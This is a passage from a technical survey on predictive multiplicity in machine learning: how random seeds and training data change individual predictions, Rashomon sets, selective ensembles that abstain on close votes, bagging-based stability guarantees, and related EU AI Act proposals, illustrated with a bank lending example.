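Miller and Blume therefore also measure the empirical prediction interval width. They take one person's predicted risks from all the runs and subtract the 2.5th percentile from the 97.5th. A width of 0.14 means that the middle 95% of those risks span 14 percentage points. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes two alternatives, the variance of the predicted probabilities and their range (the highest minus the lowest). The range can only grow as the bank trains more models, so ranges from 10 runs and from 1,000 runs are not comparable.

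Miller and Blume retrained each type of model 100 times in each condition and tested it on 10,000 people. In one condition they drew new training data for every run. In the other they kept the data fixed and changed only the seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the batches. They used simulated patients, whose true risk they knew, and records from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days.

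Standard scores were similar for all the models. With 500 training records, average accuracy on the simulated data was between 72% and 74% for every type of model, but individual predictions varied much more. The table gives averages for simulated patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, just below the decision threshold of about 0.53.

| Model | Training records | Width, new data | Width, new seed | Flip rate, new data | Flip rate, new seed |
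|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic optimiser | 500 | 0.260 | 0 | 0.304 | 0 |
| | 5,000 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.104 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, stochastic gradient descent | 500 | 0.240 | 0.083 | 0.275 | 0.059 |
| | 5,000 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.130 | 0.101 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 500 | 0.491 | 0.137 | 0.398 | 0.062 |
| | 5,000 | 0.154 | 0.093 | 0.155 | 0.069 |

Miller and Blume's figures only partly support their description of the seed's effect in neural networks as comparable to that of new data. With 500 records, the interval from changing the seed was 28% as wide as the one from changing the data. With 5,000 records it was 60% as wide, mainly because more data greatly reduced the variation between data samples. For a bank with many records, the seed might therefore account for a larger share of the instability, even though the total is smaller.

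The optimiser matters too. The seed did affect logistic regression when the researchers trained it with stochastic gradient descent, probably because that method stops near the single best solution rather than exactly on it.

Decisions were sometimes stable even when intervals were wide. With 500 records and only the seed changing, the two-layer network gave patients with a true risk between 0.2 and 0.3 an average interval width of 0.099, but their decisions almost never changed (a flip rate of 0.004). In the heart attack data, predictions varied most for high-risk patients, whose risk was well above the treatment threshold of about 7%. The bank would need the flip rate to judge how stable its approvals are, and the interval width if it also used the score to set interest rates.

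### Averages over runs and worst cases over a Rashomon set

All of these measures depend on how often training produces each kind of model. If only one run in 10,000 produces a model that would approve a loan applicant, the agreement rate is 0.9999 and the disagreement is almost zero. The applicant might still object that an equally good model would have approved the loan.

That objection is about the Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give believable but incompatible accounts of the same crime. For a class of models $\mathcal H$, a dataset $S$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, it is

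$$\mathcal R = \{h\in\mathcal H : L_S(h) \le L_S(h_S)+\epsilon\}$$

where $L_S(h)$ is the error rate of model $h$ and $h_S$ is the model with the lowest error rate. If the best model is wrong about 10% of applicants and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong about at most 11%. It doesn't matter how likely training is to find them. The worst-case question is whether any of these models would change the applicant's result.

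One model with a conflicting prediction is enough to show that the prediction depends on which model was chosen, but ruling out such a model requires searching the whole set, which is possible only for a few simple kinds of model. Frohnapfel and colleagues compared a partial search with a complete one, using small decision trees and the COMPAS data on reoffending. In the complete set of over two million trees, 52% of people received conflicting predictions from at least two trees. With only 500 trees, the researchers found conflicts for 48%.

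Models in a large Rashomon set do not necessarily disagree much. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied predictions of whether a released prisoner will return to prison for a new crime, a task for which prisons in Catalonia have used software since 2009. From records of about 17,500 releases, they built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across demographic groups. Two randomly chosen models agreed on a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people.

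To see how bad things could have been, Singh and Castillo derived the lowest possible average self-consistency for any $K$ models. If $r$ of the models are wrong about a person, then $r(K-r)$ pairs disagree. The average over everyone is worst when the errors are spread as evenly as possible. If $\bar L$ is the models' average error rate, $\mu = K\bar L$ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\mu$, then

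$$\text{average self-consistency} \ge 1-\frac{\mu(K-\mu)-\delta(1-\delta)}{K(K-1)/2}$$

If ten models are each wrong about 10% of people, their average self-consistency can be as low as 0.8, which happens when exactly one model is wrong about each person. If they all make the same mistakes, it is 1. Singh and Castillo started their search from scoring models with an error rate of roughly 35%. For 78 models with a 35% error rate, the minimum average self-consistency is about 0.54, far below the 0.91 they observed.

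Agreement was high because the models' errors overlapped. The models gave quite different weights to the same facts about a prisoner but mostly made the same predictions, which differed mainly for people close to the threshold. Using smaller groups of 5 to 25 models made little difference. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have helped, since every model had to lower the risk score when a prisoner made progress in rehabilitation. They also point out that even if all 78 models agree on a person's prediction, another model in the Rashomon set might give a different one.

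They propose using the lowest risk score from any of the models for people the models disagreed about, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. This raised accuracy on the test data to 71%, from 65% with the single scoring models. It also cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as reoffenders from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%.

A worst-case measure can also be a poor guide to which predictions are wrong. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment*, Bhupatiraju (2026) tested one on software that predicts what type of mature cell a developing cell will become. A biologist must choose many settings for the software, and many combinations fit the data about equally well. For each cell and each of these combinations, Bhupatiraju calculated a margin, the probability of the original model's predicted type minus that of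 the best alternative. A cell was certified if its lowest margin was positive, meaning that none of these combinations changed the prediction.

Bhupatiraju then used simulated cells to check how well the lowest margin separated wrong predictions from correct ones. Its AUC was 0.682, compared with 0.965 for the margin of the original model alone and 0.854 for the variation between seeds. The differences in the models' settings mattered more than the number of models. The lowest margin reached 0.933 with four models that differed only in their seeds, but only 0.701 with four that had different settings. The minimum depends on whichever model disagrees most, and in a varied set that disagreement may reflect the model's unusual settings more than the cell. Using the median margin raised the AUC to 0.973, which was not significantly better than the original model alone.

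Predictions that received the yes-or-no certificate were still wrong less often than the others. In the simulations, 4.9% of predictions for certified cells were wrong, against 28.5% for the rest. In real blood cells whose descendants researchers had tracked with genetic barcodes, the figures were 11.3% and 27.7%. But in simulations where the cells did not split into two types, the software certified about 97% of them, because every combination of settings forced the same false choice between two types. The models agreed because they shared an assumption, much as the bank's networks may all learn the same prejudice from its old decisions.

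These results count against using the worst case to rank predictions by how likely they are to be correct. A worst-case stability guarantee could still be true, because it covers only whether the prediction changes. The bank can use the agreement rate to tell what would probably have happened with another seed, and the Rashomon set to tell whether any comparable model could have approved the loan.

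### A proposed use under the EU AI Act

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that European law already gives companies a reason to measure this kind of disagreement. The EU's AI Act sets special rules for high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, education and access to essential services such as credit. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documents that cover "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons", and Article 13 requires similar information, where appropriate, for the organisations that use the system. The Act doesn't explain how to choose these people or measure accuracy for one of them.

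Frohnapfel and colleagues propose the conflict ratio, the share of models that disagree with the majority about a case. The company that develops a system would keep a small set of alternative models with similar accuracy and supply a tool that runs them all on any new case. A bank using the system could see that 48% of the models disagreed with the majority about applicant B and pass the case to a loan officer. For a whole dataset, the developer would report $\delta$-ambiguity, the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level. The researchers acknowledge that the Act does not currently require users such as the bank to check individual cases this way.

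Their experiments suggest that changing only the seed and the model's settings would miss many conflicts. In one experiment, half the points in an artificial dataset had labels that were effectively coin tosses, so the models should have split evenly on them. However, 10,000 decision trees trained on the same data mostly agreed with each other. With random resamples of the data, 200 trees came much closer to the correct conflict ratios. Resampling also revealed more conflicts in a test with US census data on employment. The size of the gap may differ for neural networks, which usually depend more on the seed than decision trees do.

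The proposal has a weakness as a reading of the law, because a low conflict ratio doesn't show that the models are accurate. They may all be wrong, so the bank would still need to compare predictions with actual repayments. A high ratio is good evidence that the models can't reliably decide a case. Technical standards will define what counts as adequate evidence, but Frohnapfel and colleagues note that these were unfinished when they wrote.

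Companies also have longer to prepare than the proposal assumed. Frohnapfel and colleagues expected most of the high-risk rules to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved the date for uses such as lending and hiring to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mainly delayed the rules and changed little of substance.

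## Certifying a prediction by retraining and voting

If at least nine of ten networks refuse an applicant, most other networks from the same pipeline would very probably refuse too, so the bank doesn't need thousands of runs to identify the majority label. Black and colleagues turned this idea into the selective ensemble, a group of retrained networks that answers by majority vote and abstains when the vote is too close.

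### How the vote works

The bank fixes its training pipeline, draws $n$ random seeds independently and trains one network from each. It does this once and keeps all $n$ networks. For each applicant it then follows four steps:

1. Every network predicts a label, and the bank counts the votes.
2. The bank takes the vote counts of the two leading labels, $n_A$ and $n_B$, and ignores the rest.
3. It calculates how often $n_A+n_B$ tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as these votes did. This is the p-value of a two-sided binomial test.
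4. If the p-value is at most a chosen level $\alpha$, usually 0.05, the ensemble gives label A. Otherwise it abstains.

With two labels, a majority of $k$ votes out of $n$ has the p-value

$$2\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely sequences. Eleven of them contain at least nine heads and eleven contain at least nine tails, so a vote of nine to one has a p-value of 22/1,024, or 0.021, and the ensemble answers. A vote of eight to two has a p-value of 112/1,024, or 0.109, so the ensemble abstains. Five networks cannot pass the test, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625.

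| Networks | Votes needed at the 5% level | p-value of that vote | Votes needed at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None suffice | 0.0625 if unanimous | None suffice |
| 10 | 9 | 0.021 | 10 |
| 15 | 12 | 0.035 | 13 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.041 | 17 |

With more than two labels, the result depends on how the minority splits. Eight votes out of ten are not enough if the other two networks predict the same label. If they predict two different labels, the test compares eight votes with one, the p-value is 0.039, and the ensemble returns the majority label.

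### The theorem and why it holds

Write $\hat g(x)$ for the ensemble's output on input $x$ and $g(x)$ for the mode prediction. Black and colleagues prove that for every input

$$\Pr\left[\hat g(x)\neq \text{abstain}\ \text{ and }\ \hat g(x)\neq g(x)\right]\le\alpha$$

The probability is over the random seeds of the $n$ networks. The theorem holds for any architecture, data and level of accuracy, but the seeds must be drawn independently from the distribution that the certificate is about.

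Suppose there are only two labels and the mode prediction is "refuse", so each network approves with a probability of at most one half. An ensemble of ten gives the wrong label only if at least nine networks approve. This is most likely when the probability of approval is one half, and its probability is then 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. At least nine refusals would be equally likely in that case, and the test's p-value counts them too, but they would give the right label. The chance of error is therefore at most half the test's p-value threshold.

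For yes-or-no decisions, then, the bank could use a one-sided test, which counts only one of the two tails. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) proves a similar result for comparing two normal averages and calls it surprising. Under a one-sided test, five unanimous networks are enough, because the chance that the wrong label wins all five votes is at most 1 in 32 (3.1%). Ensembles of 10, 15 or 20 need as many votes as before, because requiring one fewer would raise the maximum chance of error to just above 5%.

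With more than two labels, any of several wrong ones might win by luck. The proof for this case starts from a fact that *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) sets out. Given the total votes for two labels, the number for one of them is distributed like the number of heads in that many coin tosses, and the coin is fair if the labels are equally likely. Two equally likely labels each lead half the time, and each leads by a significant margin at most $\alpha/2$ of the time, so at most a fraction $\alpha$ of each label's wins are significant. A label that is less likely than its rival wins less often and by smaller margins, so the fraction is even smaller.

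*Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) shows that comparing the winner with the runner-up is enough, however many labels there are. Summed over the wrong labels, the chance of a wrong answer is at most $\alpha$ times the chance that a wrong label wins, and so at most $\alpha$. Other researchers had already used this test to certify predictions against altered inputs, by counting one model's votes on noisy copies of an input.

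The 5% is a share of all ensembles the bank might have trained, including those that abstain, although Black and colleagues describe it in words that suggest a share of the answers. For applicant B, whose agreement rate is 0.52, an ensemble of ten answers only 2.2% of the time, giving the mode prediction 1.5% of the time and the other label 0.8% of the time. This satisfies the theorem, since 0.8% is well below 5%, but about a third of the answers B could receive are wrong. For applicant A, with an agreement rate of 0.97, the ensemble answers 97% of the time and is almost never wrong.

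The bank must also accept the first result, even if it is an abstention. If the bank trains a new ensemble each time the old one abstains, it will eventually get an answer for anyone. For an applicant on whom the networks split evenly, 20 attempts with ensembles of ten have a 35% chance of producing at least one answer.

### Results on seven datasets

Black and colleagues tested the method on five tables of records and two image collections. Two of the tables held credit records, and the others held US census records used to predict income, brain recordings of seizures, and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The image collections were photographs of clothing and microscope images of bowel tissue. For each kind of random choice, the researchers trained 500 networks on each table and 200 on each image collection. From these networks they drew 24 ensembles of each size for the tables and 10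 for the images, compared the ensembles in pairs on every test case, and repeated the draw ten times.

The results below are for networks trained from different starting weights. The second column gives the share of test cases on which at least two models predicted different labels, and the third gives the same share for ordinary majority-vote ensembles. The last column gives a theoretical limit on disagreement between two selective ensembles of 20 models each.

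| Dataset | Single networks | Ordinary ensembles of 20 | Abstention, 10 networks | Abstention, 20 networks | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57.0% | 15.5% | 29.1% | 16.5% | 43.0% |
| Census income | 8.7% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 14.8% |
| Seizures | 6.0% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 12.8% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 14.6% |
| Warfarin dose | 9.8% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 16.2% |
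| Clothing photographs | 6.1% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 3.6% | 17.2% |
| Bowel tissue | 3.7% | 1.0% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 13.8% |

No two selective ensembles gave different labels to the same test case. Ordinary voting reduced these conflicts but did not remove them. Selective ensembles avoided them by abstaining, but on six of the datasets, ensembles of 20 models abstained on fewer than 4% of cases.

German Credit, which contains only 1,000 loan applicants, was much harder. At least two of the 24 single networks disagreed on 57% of the test applicants. Ensembles of ten abstained on 29% of applicants and ensembles of 20 on 17%. At the stricter 1% level, where ten networks must be unanimous, ensembles of ten abstained on 45%. Ensembles of ten abstained less often, on 15% of applicants, when retraining removed one training record instead of changing the starting weights.

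Abstaining lost little accuracy that the bank could have relied on. On German Credit, ordinary ensembles of 20 classified 74.7% of applicants correctly. Selective ensembles classified 66.4% correctly and abstained on 16.5%. Ordinary voting was therefore correct for only half of the applicants on whom the selective ensembles abstained, no better than a coin toss. About 80% of the answers the selective ensembles gave were correct.

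Abstention rates differed between demographic groups. Ensembles of 20 abstained on 20.5% of younger German applicants and 13.0% of older ones, and on 3.0% of men and 1.3% of women in the census data. Black and colleagues advise measuring these rates separately for each group wherever the method is used for sensitive decisions.

### Whether an abstention counts as disagreement

The reported zeros depend on how the experiment treats abstentions. The theorem and the experimental results both count a conflict only when two ensembles give different labels, so they leave out cases where one ensemble refuses an applicant and another abstains. The ensembles of five, for example, abstained on every case and still had zero conflicts.

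With two labels, conflicts of this kind should almost never occur. Two ensembles of ten networks contradict each other only if at least nine networks approve the applicant in one and at least nine refuse in the other. Even when each network is equally likely to approve or refuse, that happens in about one in 4,300 pairs of ensembles.

Answering in one case and abstaining in the other is far more common. If an applicant's agreement rate is 0.9, an ensemble of ten answers with probability 0.736, so two ensembles differ in whether they answer

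$$2\times 0.736\times 0.264 = 0.39$$

or 39% of the time. Two single networks would give this applicant different labels only 18% of the time. If being sent to a loan officer is a different outcome from being refused by the computer, the ensemble has made this applicant's treatment depend more on the seeds.

Training more networks changes which applicants are affected by the choice of seeds, but does not remove the problem. At an agreement rate of 0.9, two ensembles of 20 networks differ in whether they give an answer in only 2% of cases, but at a rate of 0.8 they differ in 31%. There are always some applicants between those who nearly always get an answer and those who nearly never do, and whether they get one depends on which seeds the bank drew.

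Black and colleagues do count these cases in a second result, which bounds how often two selective ensembles differ in any way. Let $\beta$ be an upper bound on the average abstention rate. Two ensembles can differ only if at least one of them abstains or gives a label other than the mode prediction. Adding up the probabilities of these four events gives a limit of

$$2(\alpha+\beta)$$

on their average rate of disagreement. The last column of the table applies this formula with $\alpha = 0.05$ and the measured abstention rates. The limits are weak. On every dataset except German Credit, the limit is higher than the share of cases on which any two single networks disagreed. The formula therefore doesn't prove that selective ensembles treat people more consistently than single networks do.

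The abstention rates alone give a closer estimate. If ensembles abstain on a share $\beta$ of cases on average, the share of cases where one ensemble answers and another abstains is at most $2\beta(1-\beta)$. For German Credit, this gives up to 41% with ten networks and up to 28% with twenty. For the census data with twenty networks, it is under 5%.

### From the majority label to the agreement rate

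A selective ensemble's answer identifies the mode prediction, however narrow the majority. With 1,000 networks, 532 votes are enough to pass the test at the 5% level. If 55% of all possible networks would refuse an applicant a loan, an ensemble of that size would answer "refuse" about 88% of the time. That answer would be correct about the majority, but 45% of new training runs would still approve the loan.

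This matters most if the bank uses the ensemble only as a test and then deploys a single network. The theorem does not guarantee how often a single network gives the mode prediction. To certify that, the bank needs a lower confidence bound on the agreement rate, a figure the true rate falls below only if the bank drew an unlucky sample.

The calculation is simplest when all $n$ networks agree. If the agreement rate were $a$, the chance of $n$ votes in a row for the mode prediction would be $a^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the lowest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

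$$a_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

Twenty unanimous runs support an agreement rate of at least 86%. Supporting a rate of at least 95% takes 59 unanimous runs, and 99% takes 299. If the bank wants to allow for one dissenting network, it must plan for 93 runs to support 95%.

Votes that just pass the selective ensemble's test support much weaker claims about a single network. Nine votes out of ten support an agreement rate of at least 61%, twelve out of fifteen at least 56%, and fifteen out of twenty at least 54%. Without the vote count, an answer from a larger ensemble is weaker evidence of a high agreement rate, because larger ensembles accept narrower majorities. The bank should therefore keep the vote count along with the label.

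### Certifying many people together

The 5% limit applies to each applicant separately. Among 1,000 applicants, the theorem allows an average of up to 50 wrong answers. The actual number is likely to be much smaller, because errors are likely only for applicants on whom the networks are closely split, and the ensemble usually abstains in those cases. But the bank can't promise that all of its answers match the mode prediction.

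To make that promise with 95% confidence, the bank can again divide the permitted error among the 1,000 applicants, testing each one at a level of 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. This method, called the Bonferroni correction, is valid even though the same networks vote on every applicant, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the chances of the individual errors.

A unanimous vote of $n$ networks has a p-value of $2/2^n$, which first falls below 0.00005 at $n = 16$. The bank therefore needs at least 16 networks. With exactly 16, a single dissenting vote forces an abstention, so Applicant A, with an agreement rate of 0.97, would get an answer only 61% of the time. With 20 networks, 19 matching votes are enough.

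The number of networks needed grows slowly with the number of people. Certifying 10,000 applicants takes at least 19 unanimous networks, only three more than for 1,000. Certifying a high agreement rate for everyone takes more networks. The bank needs 194 unanimous networks to support a rate of 95% for each of 1,000 applicants at once, compared with 59 for one applicant.

### Requiring a larger majority

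Cooper and colleagues object that reliably identifying the majority is not a good enough reason to answer. If the networks split 52 to 48, they argue, the decision is still arbitrary, however certain the bank is about which side has the majority. Their method abstains unless the majority is large.

They vary the training data by training each of their 101 models on a bootstrap sample, a new dataset of the same size made by drawing records at random from the original with replacement, so that some records appear several times and others not at all. This imitates collecting different data. They deliberately minimize other sources of randomness, so their results mostly concern the effect of which records are in the training data. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) studies the same kind of arbitrariness, and likewise proposes that a model abstain on people whose predictions depend too much on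 the sample.

For each person, Cooper and colleagues estimate self-consistency from the share of pairs of models that agree. Their method gives a prediction if this estimate reaches a chosen threshold, which was 0.75 in their experiments. With 101 models, that takes at least 87 votes, while the selective ensemble's test would accept 61. However, they state no error probability for the threshold. By the same kind of calculation as before, 87 votes out of 101 support an agreement rate of about 79% across bootstrap samples, a little below the 85% that corresponds to a self-consistency of 0.75.

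Such a strict rule can lead to many abstentions. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tried what they call super ensembling, where each of the 101 voters is itself a group of models that decides by majority vote. For most datasets, each group has 41 or 51 models. The table compares this with the simple version. The error rates for the two ensembles cover only the people who received an answer.

| Data and type of model | Group | Error, single model | Abstention, simple | Error, simple | Abstention, super | Error, super |
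|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS), random forests | Non-white | 36.9% | 53.9% | 23.3% | 10.6% | 32.3% |
| | White | 35.9% | 53.6% | 23.9% | 10.8% | 30.2% |
| Census income, random forests | Women | 9.0% | 11.2% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| | Men | 21.2% | 28.4% | 10.7% | 5.4% | 17.3% |
| German Credit, decision trees | Women | 33.0% | 65.2% | 9.8% | 19.9% | 20.3% |
| | Men | 31.9% | 65.2% | 9.5% | 17.1% | 20.2% |
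| Taiwanese credit, logistic regression | Women | 17.8% | 2.1% | 17.0% | 0.4% | 17.5% |
| | Men | 20.9% | 2.5% | 20.1% | 0.4% | 20.7% |

The simple method made far fewer errors wherever it abstained a lot, because the models were often wrong about the people they disagreed on. In the census data, close to 40% of predictions for these people were wrong, compared with 17% for everyone.

Such a low error rate can hide a skew in who gets an answer, as it did on the German Credit dataset. The decision trees answered for only about a third of applicants, and predicted good credit for 98% of the men and nearly all of the women in that third. A single tree predicted good credit for about 71% of all applicants. The trees gave no answer for almost everyone whom a single tree might have predicted to have bad credit.

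Super ensembling reduced abstentions sharply, but it partly brings back the problem that Cooper and colleagues set out to solve. Suppose 60% of single models would refuse an applicant. If the models voted independently, about 93% of 51-model majorities would refuse, which easily passes the threshold. The applicant would get a stable answer based on a rather narrow majority of single models. In practice, the models in each group share a bootstrap sample, which weakens the effect.

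The study's main purpose was to test claims about fairness. Researchers often measure a model's fairness by comparing its error rates between groups, and many have reported large gaps on these datasets after training only a few models. Cooper and colleagues found that error rates varied too much between models for such comparisons to be reliable. The gaps averaged over many models were small on all but two tasks, one of which used the census income data. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the false positive rate differed between white and non-white people by 2.1 percentage points for single models, 3.0 for simple ensembles and 1.8 for super ensembles. The ensemble figures exclude everyone on whom the method abstained, so they don't show whether the whole process, including the decisions made another way for those people, treats the groups equally.

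### Smaller ensembles and learned abstention

An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computing to train and run as a single network. This hardly matters for small models. Cooper and colleagues trained several million models in about ten hours of computing. For a network that takes weeks to train, even ten runs may be too many, and researchers have more recently tried fewer.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) compares single models with ensembles of two, five and ten that can abstain. The ensembles were more accurate than single models and agreed with each other more often. On one set of X-rays, however, they kept making the same mistakes, which the study attributes to biases that all the models shared. The measure of agreement leaves out cases where another ensemble of the same size would abstain. The study calls the resulting figures conservative, but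 they overstate the method's consistency if it matters that a patient could get a diagnosis from one ensemble and none from another. Ensembles of two or five are also too small to pass the two-sided test at the 5% level, so their answers don't carry the guarantee of a selective ensemble.

*CHASE* (2026) trains only three networks, each from a different seed, to classify sequences. It averages their outputs and passes measures of their disagreement to a small additional network, which learns when to abstain. Training penalizes wrong answers fully and correct answers to ambiguous cases partially, so the system learns to abstain even on some cases it would have got right. This may be sensible when compute is limited, but it doesn't certify stability, because three unanimous votes have a p-value of 0.25 and the learned rule has no proven error probability for each input.

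### Who decides the remaining cases

Black and colleagues leave it to each application to decide whether an abstention counts as a failure. A bank can't leave an applicant without an answer, so it would probably pass the case to a loan officer. Cooper and colleagues make a similar suggestion and argue that abstaining more often for one group is better than giving that group more arbitrary predictions. With their simple method, people would have to decide more than half of the COMPAS cases.

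Human review removes the influence of the seed only if the reviewers' decisions don't depend on the model. If the loan officer sees a score from one network, a different seed might still change the decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested for this kind of influence at a highly selective US university.

The university had stopped requiring standardised test scores and wanted another signal to help admissions officers decide which applications to look at first. The researchers trained two models to predict, from past admissions decisions, whether an applicant would get in. Both used the same method and kinds of information, but the first learned from one year of applications and the second from two. Their accuracy was similar, with AUCs of 0.869 and 0.878 on one validation set. The researchers converted each model's predictions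 into scores from 1 to 10, according to which tenth of the applicants each prediction fell in.

For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 cycle, a random draw determined which model's score the officers saw. The officers didn't know which model it came from. The two scores differed for 14,305 applicants (73.2%), most often for those in the middle of the range. For these applicants, chance decided whether the officers saw the higher or the lower score, so Lee and colleagues could measure the effect of a more favourable score without deliberately giving anyone a worse model.

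Seeing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33 (p = 0.21), so the data are compatible with no effect. The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened. The results for a few particular gaps were statistically significant, but some were positive and others negative. Among applicants to whom at least one model gave a 9 or 10, the estimated effect was slightly negative.

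Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw. The evidence is weaker than it first appears because so few applicants were admitted. Among applicants whose two scores differed, about 4.0% were admitted when officers saw the lower score and 4.4% when they saw the higher one. The experiment rules out a large effect, but the confidence interval extends to an increase of about one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter and would matter to many applicants.

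The study also can't show why the effect was small. The admissions officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them but ignored modest differences. They were experienced, they read essays and recommendation letters that the models captured only partly or not at all, and the university presented the score as a rough guide that never decided a case automatically. A loan officer with five minutes per file and a recommendation on the screen might behave differently. The two models also differed in their training data, not just their seeds.

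Lee and colleagues review studies of other settings, which give mixed results. Child welfare workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, which suggests that they could correct some errors. Judges in Kentucky more often overrode a recommended bail decision to impose harsher conditions when the defendant was Black. In an experiment, people monitoring an automated system were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

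In the admissions experiment, the officers saw a score for every applicant. A bank that abstains could instead withhold the networks' predictions from the loan officer. The seeds would then affect which applicants the officer sees, but not the officer's decisions about them. The result might also depend on which officer reviews the file, which a certificate based on retraining doesn't cover.

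## Guarantees that also hold when the training data change

A refused applicant can object to the training data as well as to the random seed. The bank's loan records would be slightly different if one past customer had borrowed elsewhere, and completely different if the bank had opened in another town with the same kinds of customers. Black and colleagues' voting method can cover a missing record if the bank treats the omission as one more random choice. Other researchers have directly proved guarantees that hold when the data change, mostly by averaging many models before choosing a label.

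### How averaging limits the influence of one record

Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, measure stability by removing one training record at a time. Write $\hat f(x)$ for the score that applicant $x$ gets from a model trained on all $n$ records, and $\hat f^{\setminus i}(x)$ for the score after removing record $i$ and retraining. A training method is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-stable if, for every dataset of $n$ records and every applicant,

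$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr\left[\,|\hat f(x)-\hat f^{\setminus i}(x)|>\varepsilon\,\right]\le\delta$$

where the probability is over the random seed. In other words, removing a randomly chosen record moves the score by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$.

Many training methods are not stable in this sense, but bagging makes them so. Bagging, which Breiman proposed in 1996, trains each of many models on its own random selection of the records, called a bag, and averages their scores. In the version used here, each bag contains a share $p$ of the records, with no repeats. Soloff and colleagues prove that the average over all possible bags and seeds is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-stable whenever

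$$\delta\varepsilon^2\ge\frac{1}{4(n-1)}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The theorem requires only that scores lie between 0 and 1, so it holds for any data and any kind of model, including very unstable ones.

If each bag contains half the records, the last fraction equals 1, and at most about $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ records can each move an applicant's score by more than $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this limit is about 100 records, whether the bank has a thousand or a million.

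The proof uses the fact that every record is missing from some bags. Removing record $i$ from the dataset has the same effect as averaging only the models whose bags lacked it. The record is therefore influential only if models trained with it give noticeably different scores from models trained without it. Scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, and each influential record must account for part of that variance, so only a limited number of records can be influential.

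Soloff and colleagues also construct a training method whose bagged version is not stable when $\delta\varepsilon^2$ is about a third of the limit in the theorem. Improving the guarantee by much would therefore require assumptions about the model.

### What a finite number of models adds

The bank can't average over all possible bags. For an average of $B$ models, the guarantee becomes

$$\left(\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2}{B}\ln\frac{4}{\delta'}}\,,\ \ \delta+\delta'\right)\text{-stable}$$

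for any $\delta'$ above zero. With 10,000 loan records, half of them in each bag, and $\delta = 0.05$, the ideal average has $\varepsilon = 0.022$. With 1,000 networks and $\delta' = 0.05$, the extra term is 0.094, so the guarantee is that the score moves by more than 0.116 at most 10% of the time. Reducing the extra term to 0.022 would take about 17,500 networks.

The extra term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far each average of $B$ models is likely to be from the ideal average. The same calculation therefore covers the choice of seeds. If the bank keeps the same records and trains another 1,000 networks with new seeds and new bags, the probability that an applicant's two average scores differ by more than 0.094 is at most 5%.

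### Records that the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee allows a few records to have a large effect. Soloff and colleagues give the example of a model that memorises its training data, scoring 1 for anyone in it and 0 for everyone else. If half the bags contain a particular person's record, that person's average score is 0.5, and removing the record reduces the average to 0.

Smaller bags protect against this, because no single record can move the ideal average by more than $p$. If each bag holds 1% of the records, the limit is 0.01, but each of the bank's networks would learn from only 100 loans and would probably be less accurate.

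The bank might instead test whether its existing training method is stable. Soloff and colleagues cite a result by Kim and Barber showing that this is nearly impossible if the bank can only run the method on data and look at its predictions. Suppose the bank has only as much data as it normally trains on, and wants a test that declares an unstable method stable at most 5% of the time. Then for $\delta = 0.05$, the test can recognise a stable method at most 5.3% of the time, which is hardly better than declaring methods stable at random 5% of the time. Bagging doesn't need such a test because its stability follows from how it builds the average.

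### Why a stable score can still give an unstable label

If the threshold is 0.5 and removing one training record lowers an applicant's average score from 0.501 to 0.499, the applicant loses the loan. Averaging over more models doesn't help an applicant whose ideal average is almost exactly at the threshold.

*Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2025) describes a classifier that handles changes in the training data by sometimes returning more than one label. The usual rule, argmax, returns the label with the highest score. The inflated argmax returns every label that a small change in the scores could put first by a clear margin.

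Write the scores as a list $w = (w_1,\dots,w_L)$, with one score for each of $L$ labels. Label $j$ is a clear winner if it leads every other label by at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$. If $R_j^\varepsilon$ is the set of all score lists in which this is true, then

$$\operatorname{argmax}^{\varepsilon}(w)=\{\,j:\operatorname{dist}(w,R_j^{\varepsilon})<\varepsilon\,\}$$

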